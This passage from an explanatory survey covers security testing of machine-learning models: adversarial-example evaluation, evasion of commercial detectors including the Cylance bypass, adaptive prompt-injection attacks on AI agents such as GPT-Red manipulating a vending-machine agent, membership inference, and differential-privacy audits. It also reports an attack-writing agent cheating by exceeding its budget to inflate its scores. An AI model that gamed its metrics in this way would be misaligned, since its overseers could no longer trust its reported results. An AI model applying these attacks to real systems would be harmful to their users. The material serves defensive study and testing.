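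The k-Winners-Take-All defence had the largest drop in robust accuracy. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change in the input can abruptly change which values are kept, and this makes the gradient a poor guide for attacks. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done better than the white-box attacks by more than 10 points, which is a sign of gradient masking. They reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

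AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. The tester should then write an adaptive attack, which has usually been work for specialists. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write such attacks automatically. The robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All can also fall below 7.40%. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack reduced it to 0.16% on another version, which also had adversarial training.

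## Does a good robustness score hold against real attackers?

A RobustBench score measures robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights, computes gradients and changes every pixel slightly. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that people who attack working systems rarely do any of this. Several of the researchers worked for companies that run such systems, including Meta and Norton, so they could examine what detectors face in daily use.

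### How attackers evade working detectors

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The word "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to analyze screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 the detector's results were inconclusive for 9,174 pages, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector.

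The alterations were crude, and none of them required computing a gradient. Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. Their sample also leaves out the most successful evasions, because analysts would never have seen a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence. Gradient attacks often cause such high-confidence errors.

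A working system also has more parts than a benchmark. At Facebook, a spam post has to get past four layers of checks: automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and finally forbidden content. Only the last layer resembles the single classifier in most research papers. The first would interrupt the long series of rapid queries that many black-box attacks need. A blocked spammer also usually cannot tell which layer blocked the post.

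Researchers often measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries it uses, but a 2021 contest showed that this can be misleading. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used the fewest queries but finished on the 42nd and last day. The third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished by day 12. The winners spent part of their time waiting to see how their rivals did, but their method also took great skill with HTML, so a criminal who can send queries freely would have little reason to copy it.

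Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that security is mainly a matter of economics. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why defenders should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detectors. Yet of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% used image data and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

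### Why test the worst case anyway?

Attackers' methods depend on what is easy to do, and that can change faster than a hospital replaces its software. A worst-case test does not require guessing who will attack or how skilled they will be. Attack tools also spread through free toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox, which let people run PGD without working out the mathematics themselves.

White-box access is also more common than it may seem. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify the types of attached files. Gmail sends each file to a scanner for its type, so a PDF that Magika mistakes for something else may never reach the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was running the same version, so anyone could compute its gradients.

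The researchers adapted a gradient attack from work on language models to change only bytes that a file does not need to work. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common file types. With Gmail's permission, they then emailed a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had made this easier by choosing a file that popular antivirus programs missed and by removing its ".pdf" extension, which Gmail also checks.

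Keeping the weights secret helped only partly. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time against a retrained copy of the model, down from 90%. An attacker could recover much of the difference by training several substitute models and fooling them all at once. Nasr and colleagues then built a version that even a well-resourced attacker could fool only 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes, and Google put it into use. They aimed to stop Magika being the weakest part of the system, a more modest goal than full robustness and one in line with the work of Apruzzese and colleagues.

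The Gmail attack shows that using gradients can be a practical way to attack a widely used system. Researchers carried it out, so it does not show that criminals use gradients.

### Where small budgets stop making sense

A perturbation budget for images limits changes so that a person looking at the altered picture should still see the same thing. Nasr and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for malware. A file is malicious because of what it does, however many bytes the attacker has changed. An attacker could rewrite 1,000 bytes of a comment in a web page without altering anything on the screen.

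An attacker's changes must leave the file able to open and run. Its header has to be right, its checksums may have to match, and its internal structure has to stay intact. Researchers call these problem-space constraints. They leave attackers plenty of room. In most common binary formats, Nasr and colleagues could free more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes for changes. The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but it does not limit a real attacker.

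Ignoring these constraints can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. For example, network intrusion detectors use traffic measurements that depend on one another, and a gradient attack may produce a combination of values that no real connection could have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives this as one reason such attacks are impractical in that field, along with attackers' lack of access to the detector's weights and outputs.

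An attacker who puts a sticker on a physical object, such as a road sign, cannot choose the distance, angle or light in which a car's camera will see it, so a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next. A realistic test therefore averages the gradient over many simulated views, much as testers do for defences that randomly change an input. The sticker does not have to be faint, so the test limits the area it can cover instead of how visible it is.

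Text has no equivalent of making a pixel one step brighter, because replacing a word is visible and may change a sentence's meaning completely or hardly at all. Tests of language models therefore usually limit which text the attacker can write, such as a single email in an inbox, with little or no limit on its content.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

One well-documented evasion of a commercial product did not rely on small changes. CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. On 18 July 2019, two researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which described a way to make the product accept almost any malicious program.

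The researchers, who said they were not AI experts, turned on the product's detailed logging and found that it scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The encrypted model and the software to run it were both on the customer's computer, so they could score as many files as they liked in private. By studying the code, they learned that the model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file.

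They also found a second mechanism that could override the model's verdict for certain families of programs, including an online game. The researchers guessed that the game had once caused false alarms, and that Cylance had then trained the model to treat similar files as safe. When they added text from the game to the end of a well-known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to +999, and the tool still worked exactly as before.

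Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 88.54% of a set of 384 malicious files. BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, disputed that the bypass was "universal". On 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) said that the technique defeated only one anti-malware component, and only in certain circumstances. The method had a 50% success rate in Cylance's internal tests. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official warning published on 1 August, gave both Cylance's figure and one of about 85%, and noted that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

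BlackBerry's fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published method but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still allow others. It advised customers to keep other defences in place.

In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, an outside testing company, had tried the original technique and some new ones on the updated product, which blocked every sample. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition but that it could not check the business edition. Some medical equipment was also affected, and BD's *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability* warned hospitals that workstations in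 certain BD products ran the software.

This case supports both sides of the argument about realism. The attackers computed no gradients, and they added about 60 kilobytes of text, more than any small-norm test would have allowed. But they found the weakness because they had a copy of the model, as a white-box test assumes. A hospital that runs a supplier's scan-sorting model on its own machines should assume that a determined attacker can get a copy too.

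### Evasion tests for language models

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models face the same testing problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 such published defences. Most of the developers of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but many had tested only against a fixed list of known attack prompts, or had run a standard attack without adapting it to their defence.

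Nasr and colleagues built their attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores how the target responds, and uses the most promising prompts to write the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways: with gradients, with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, with an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising prompts, and with an online contest of more than 500 human participants. They chose the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence, and allowed the attacker a large amount of computing power.

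| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
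| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On fixed prompts, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign.

Gradient attacks, the standard tool for images, were unreliable here. Human contestants did best, collectively succeeding in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. That comparison sets hundreds of people against one algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how a typical human tester would do.

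Nasr and colleagues asked whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not consider how much this would cost, so their study does not settle the economic objection. They also accept that detectors have some practical value in stopping unsophisticated attackers, the kind that Apruzzese and colleagues found in their phishing data.

Passing a fixed set of test prompts is weak evidence of security. Every prompt in the set once worked against some earlier model, and developers may have trained their defence on similar ones. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the defence recognises old attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A fixed set is still worth running, because anyone can break a system that fails it by copying a known prompt.

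According to *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces an automated method for testing AI agents, a test that omits a whole technique of prompt injection can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the techniques it does use. Testers also need to check the scoring, because the models they use as automatic judges can be fooled. Nasr and colleagues inspected their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

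### AI agents as attackers

The need for specialists has made adaptive attacks expensive for testers and criminals alike, but AI agents are starting to remove that cost.

To build *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 that described varied image defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, written to be easy to analyse. For each defence, an agent receives the paper and the code and must write a program that produces adversarial images.

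In the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real research defences. Results on the exercises were a poor guide to results on real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 75% and 79% on the exercises, but 13% and 30% on the real defences. The exercises were rewritten versions of published defences, so much of the difficulty probably lay in the messy original code and not in the defences themselves. Later models are much better at working with such code, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

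*Claudini* (2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gave agents the more general task of inventing better attack algorithms for language models. Each agent started with a library of more than 30 published methods and their results. The agent then proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it within a fixed computing budget, studied the result and tried again, often for 100 rounds. All the attacks needed white-box access.

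One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 harmful requests the agent had not seen, the agent's best algorithm got past the model 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published method. In a second experiment, agents developed algorithms on three unrelated models, using a task that did not involve prompt injection. The best of these algorithms succeeded in 100% of prompt injections against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The best published method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning.

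The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library. When one ran out of real improvements, it began to cheat, for example by using a longer attack text than the budget allowed. Its scores on the training task improved, but its results on unseen targets did not. Testers therefore need to keep some targets hidden from the agents. With that precaution, *Claudini* proposes attacks by such agents as the minimum test for any new defence.

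OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. To make the test realistic, GPT-Red could alter only one tool result, such as a web page or an email, or a few unimportant files, and it had no access to the target's weights.

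In scenarios from a 2025 public contest, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than human testers had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Attacks of this kind need no gradients and little human skill, so the economic argument against worrying about sophisticated attacks is weaker than in 2022.

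Defences have improved as well. After Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in the contest scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports later attack success rates for the Sol version of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in outside content. Even the higher rate is far below those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, though the tests differ.

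An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the tests left out the other safeguards around the model, so the true risk may be lower. It could also be higher, because GPT-5.6 had trained against attacks from the same model that tested it. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human contestants had written in 2025, but those attacks are now a fixed list. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

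## How can a tester tell whether a record was in the training data?

In membership inference, the tester starts with a complete record, such as one patient's scan with its correct label, and looks for signs in the model's answer that the training data included that record.

### Why membership can be sensitive

Membership in the training data can reveal a person's diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients with one disease, as in the earlier HIV example. The hospital's scan-sorting model was trained on all kinds of patients who had a scan, so membership reveals little more than that the person was a patient there.

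*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought membership inference to machine learning and separates its risk from what people can learn from a model about the general population. If a model reveals a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disease, anyone can apply that link to a stranger whose record was never in the training data, so leaving a person's record out would not protect them. Membership inference measures only the extra risk that people take on when they let someone train a model on their data.

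### Why models treat members differently

A model can lower its training loss by learning general patterns, which also help on new records. A large network can also memorise details of individual records, which helps only on those records. The resulting gap in performance between training records and new ones is called overfitting.

Accuracy can hide most of this gap. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It correctly classified 99.94% of its training images and 93.63% of new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new images because it was far more confident about the images it had trained on.

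Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but is not necessary. They built a malicious training algorithm whose models work almost as well as usual on new data but reveal membership to an attacker who knows how to query them. Similar accuracy on training and test data is therefore weak evidence that membership is hard to infer.

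### The loss-threshold test

Yeom and colleagues describe the attacker's task as a game. A referee trains a model on records drawn at random from a population, then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee picks a record from the training set. If it lands tails, the referee draws a new record from the same population. The attacker receives the record, its label and access to the model, and guesses whether the record came from the training set.

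Two rates describe the attacker's success. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. Yeom and colleagues call TPR minus FPR the attacker's advantage, which is zero for random guesses.

The simplest attack compares the loss with a fixed threshold τ:

answer "member" if loss(h_θ(x), y) < τ

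For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label and log is the natural logarithm. A confidence of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and a confidence of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses were members, though this is where the attack should be most reliable at finding them. None of the images with the highest 1% of losses were members.

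The attack is good at identifying images that were not in the training data, since an image with a very high loss is almost certainly new to the model. But a low loss is weak evidence that the model trained on an image, because a clear photograph of a ship, for example, gets a low loss either way.

### Shadow models

An attacker can learn more by watching how models behave on records whose membership the attacker already knows. An outsider does not have this knowledge about the hospital's own model. Shokri and colleagues solved the problem by training imitations of the target, which they called shadow models:

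1. Collect records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different parts of this collection, using the same method, or the same commercial service, that produced the target.
3. Run each shadow model on its own training records and mark the outputs "in". Run it on an equal number of other records and mark those outputs "out".
4. Train another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class of record.
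5. Query the target with the record in question and pass its output to the attack model.

An attacker without records similar to the training data can sometimes invent them. The attacker starts with a random record and repeatedly changes it, keeping each change that raises the target model's confidence in a chosen class, until that confidence is high. Shokri and colleagues tried this on a model of shopping habits trained by Google's prediction service. The attack was 90% accurate with invented records and 94% with real ones. They warn that the search may fail for high-resolution images because there are too many possible images to search.

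They also attacked a model trained on 10,000 discharge records from Texas hospitals to predict each patient's main procedure from 100 possibilities. With ten shadow models, more than 70% of the records the attack identified as training data were correctly identified for half of the procedures, and more than 85% for over 20 of them. Random guesses would have been right half the time. However, the target model was poor, with 66% accuracy on its training records and 51% on new ones, and such overfitting makes the attack easier.

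### LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack

Some records are easy for any model and others are hard, so the same confidence can mean different things. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used one threshold for all records, and that setting it separately for each record makes the attack much stronger. Carlini and colleagues did this with the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA:

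1. Train many shadow models, half with the record in their training data and half without it.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but logits roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the logits from models trained with the record, then do the same for models trained without it. This gives two bell curves.
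4. Query the target and convert its confidence to a logit. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

The resulting likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the target's answer would be if the record had been in the training data than if it had not. The attacker flags the record if the ratio is above a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare.

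Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient's scan a confidence of 0.98 in the correct label. The logit is log(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89. Shadow models trained with the scan give logits around 4, and those trained without it give logits around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The height of each curve is then proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from its mean:

with the scan: d = 0.11, so exp(−d²/2) = 0.994

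without the scan: d = 2.89, so exp(−d²/2) = 0.0153

likelihood ratio = 0.994 / 0.0153 ≈ 65

Another patient's scan might also get a confidence of 0.98 but be so easy to classify that models trained without it give logits around 3.5. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.07, which is almost no evidence of whether the scan was in the training data. The loss-threshold test would give the same result for both patients, since both scans have a loss of 0.02.

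Carlini and colleagues usually trained 256 shadow models. They chose the training sets so that every record was in exactly half of them, which let them test all the records with the same 256 models. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 would take about a day on one machine. An offline version of the attack needs less computation. The attacker trains shadow models only on data that excludes the record, then measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

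Making the hospital's API return only labels would not rule out membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that submits slightly shifted copies of an image and uses only the returned labels. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks can find many members while keeping false positives rare.

### Why average accuracy misleads

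Suppose a tester has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and an attack flags 10 of the members and 1 of the non-members. The attack correctly classifies 10 members and 999 non-members, so its accuracy is 1,009 / 2,000 = 50.45%, barely better than a coin toss, even though 10 of the 11 records it flagged are members.

An attack that flags 505 members and 496 non-members has the same accuracy as the more selective attack, but almost half of the records it flags are non-members. An attacker learns almost nothing from it about any one patient, while the more selective attack identifies ten patients as members with good confidence.

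Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They compared older attacks with LiRA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
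| Shadow models, as in Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The outlier attack gives confident predictions only for the 10% of records least like any other. It has the lowest accuracy in the table but finds far more training-set members than the loss-threshold test.

The area under the curve (AUC), another common summary, is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It has a similar weakness because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those too high to be useful to an attacker.

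### How a low base rate changes the result

The attack above gets 10 of 11 accusations right only because half of the tested records are members. An attacker who works through a list of everyone in the city will meet far more non-members. If π is the share of members among the candidates, then:

share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one candidate record in ten is a member of the training data, about 53% of the records the attack flags are members. That share falls to 9% if only one candidate in a hundred is a member.

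A likelihood ratio of 65 is also less conclusive when members are rare. It raises a 50% chance of membership to 98%, but a 1% chance to only 40%. A neighbour who saw the patient enter the hospital would start from a much higher chance than a stranger, and could learn more from the same answer.

True-positive and false-positive rates do not depend on the base rate, so they are useful for comparing attacks. But a tester must also state a base rate to say what an attacker could establish about a particular patient.

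### How reliable are the attacks as audit tools?

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier tests of LiRA made it look too strong. The target models were overfitted, half of the records were members, and researchers set the threshold using the target's own training data, which an outsider would not have. They repeated the test with better-trained models and set the threshold from shadow models alone.

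Their changes to training included more varied alterations of the images and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. In a further version, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Accusations right if 10% are members | Accusations right if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
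| Ordinary | 93.63% | 10.27% | 99.46% | 94.73% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.09% | 2.72% | 90.93% | 66.52% |
| Also starting from an ImageNet network | 97.00% | 0.52% | 70.75% | 49.13% |

The last two columns use a much stricter threshold, meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%. For the models with measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%, because a threshold that gave the intended rate on the shadow models did not always do so on the target model.

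Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, also found that altering the training images helps protect members. On CIFAR-10, a combination of techniques cut the share of members that LiRA found at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 19.56% to 0.18%, and raised test accuracy from 76.55% to 89.15%. Stopping training early cut LiRA's success from 18.28% to 0.1%, but also lowered test accuracy from 76.8% to 67.4%.

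The figure of 0.18% may understate the leak, because a better attack might find more members. When Rahmani and colleagues trained the shadow models with the same combination of techniques as the target, LiRA did worse than with conventional shadow models. They suggest that the combination adds so much randomness that the target's training is hard to reproduce.

An auditor may also want to know which patients are most exposed, but a single test is unreliable for this. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the same test 12 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On average, about half of the images flagged by at least one of two runs were flagged by both. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time.

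Ranking the images by exposure gave more consistent results. On average, 330 of the 500 most exposed images in one run were also among the 500 most exposed in another. A hospital trying to protect its most exposed patients would do better to use a broad group from the top of such a ranking than a short list of flagged records.

Wang and colleagues found that different attacks also flag different members of the training set. By combining several attacks and several runs of each, they identified five times as many CIFAR-10 members as the best single attack at a 0.1% false-positive rate. They conclude that a single attack can understate the risk, whereas Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that earlier tests overstated it. Both can be right, because a determined attacker may expose more patients than one test suggests, even though one test flagging a particular patient's record is weak evidence that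 the record was in the training data.

AI agents can now carry out simple membership tests cheaply. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions, but no code, for four tests, including a shadow-model attack. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each completed all 18 of their runs, at a total cost of $8 and $12 respectively. However, the instructions called for only four shadow models and scored the attack by its accuracy. A hospital that followed them could get a reassuring score even if the model reveals that some patients' records were in its training data.

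### Differential privacy limits every membership attack

As with adversarial examples, a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against all membership attacks by limiting how much a single record can affect training. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set A of possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

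P(training on D gives a result in A) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in A) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To apply this to membership inference, let D contain the patient's record and D′ leave it out, and let A be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so:

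TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the formula gives about 298%, so it sets no limit at that false-positive rate. Testers therefore learn little from a supplier's statement that it uses differential privacy unless the supplier also gives the value of ε.

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training process. At each step, they cap each record's influence on the weights, then add random noise in proportion to the cap. More noise gives a smaller ε but often a less accurate model.

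### Testing a claimed epsilon

Auditors can use the same formula to check a developer's claim. Rearranging it gives the smallest ε that is consistent with an attack's results:

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the tester's lower bound on ε is higher than the developer's figure, the developer's privacy claim is false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this method to test the published code for a new training technique. The technique's developers reported ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001 on the MNIST digits, and it outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30.

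This audit tested one record on many models, whereas LiRA tests many records on one model. Tramèr and colleagues gave an image the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner so that it would affect training unusually strongly, though adversarial examples can work even better. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this image, then guessed that a model had trained on the image if the model's loss on it was below 2.64. They had chosen the image and the threshold using models from earlier experiments, which they discarded to avoid biasing the result.

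The test flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. With 174 false positives, the claimed ε of 0.21 would allow only about 216 true positives. After a generous allowance for chance, the true-positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false-positive rate at most 0.274%, so ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The cause was a programming error. The code adjusted for the batch size, the number of records in each training batch, one time too many. This made the noise too small by a factor of the batch size, which was 4,096 in this experiment. The developers accepted the finding. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject their claim with 99% confidence.

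Detecting smaller errors requires a more sensitive audit. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), researchers deliberately added too little noise to training with a claimed ε of 1.27. Their improved method detected the error when the true value was 1.57, while simpler methods missed it even at 2.17. In *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), auditors also succeeded with software that generates synthetic data, measuring ε at 2.03 and 3.92 where the software claimed 1.0 and 2.0, close to the true size of the error.

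Training thousands of copies of a large model is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a method that trains the model only once. The auditor includes or leaves out many test records at random, trains the model, and guesses which records were included, abstaining when unsure. In one calculation, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 gave a lower bound of 2.675 on ε with 95% confidence.

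An audit can disprove a claimed ε but cannot confirm it. According to *It's Our Loss* (2024), a measured ε far below the claimed one may mean that the attack is too weak or that the real privacy is better than the mathematical proof guarantees.

Inspecting the code can find errors that attacks on the finished model miss. Cebere and colleagues run a program twice with the same random numbers, on datasets that differ in one record, and compare its internal values. A difference between values that should match shows where private data has leaked. They tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 errors that weakened the promised privacy.

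### Does membership inference work on large language models?

Training even one copy of a large language model is expensive, so researchers first tried attacks that needed no shadow models. Some used the model's loss on a text, and others compared that loss with the loss on slightly changed versions of the text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such attacks often did little better than guessing, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024).

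Other studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many of their tests were seriously flawed because they used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Someone who never queried the model could do well on such a test by looking for mentions of recent events. The Alan Turing Institute's advice to draw both groups from the same distribution is meant to prevent this mistake.

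Researchers did not know whether language models resist membership inference or whether the attacks had been too weak. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of the same type as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and attacked them with LiRA. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and learned from C4, a large collection of web text. In each experiment, the researchers trained each model on a random half of a pool of texts, so members and non-members did not differ by date or in any other systematic way.

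They used 128 shadow models per attack, since doubling the number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. In the main experiment, each model processed its training texts once, and larger models received proportionally more text, as is common in practice:

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
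| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing on every model but never reached 0.7. Membership inference can therefore work on language models, and earlier attacks were weak partly because of their design. But even an attacker who could train 128 similar models had limited success.

These figures do not show how exposed today's much larger commercial models are, because the AUC rose and fell without a clear trend as model size increased. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same amount of text, larger models were consistently more exposed.

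Repeated training on the same texts also increased the risk. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its training texts. When the researchers instead made two passes over half as much text, the AUC rose to 0.744. Ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. If the hospital fine-tuned a language model with several passes over a small set of referral letters, the low AUCs from single-pass training would be a poor guide to its patients' risk.

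Longer texts and texts that a model processed late in training were easier to identify. Results for individual texts were unstable, as they were for images, and many guesses changed with the order of the training texts. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. None of those 713 was easy to extract from the model, even for an attacker who already had its opening words.

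## How much training data can be reconstructed from a model?

In membership inference, the tester already has the record. A reconstruction attacker starts with less, perhaps only a name or the opening words of a letter, and tries to get the rest from the model. Researchers have called several of these attacks "inversion", although they recover different things and need different access:

| Attack | What the attacker recovers | What the attacker needs |
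|---|---|---|
| Class inversion | A typical member of one class, such as the face that goes with a name | The class label, plus the weights or confidence scores; usually similar public data as well |
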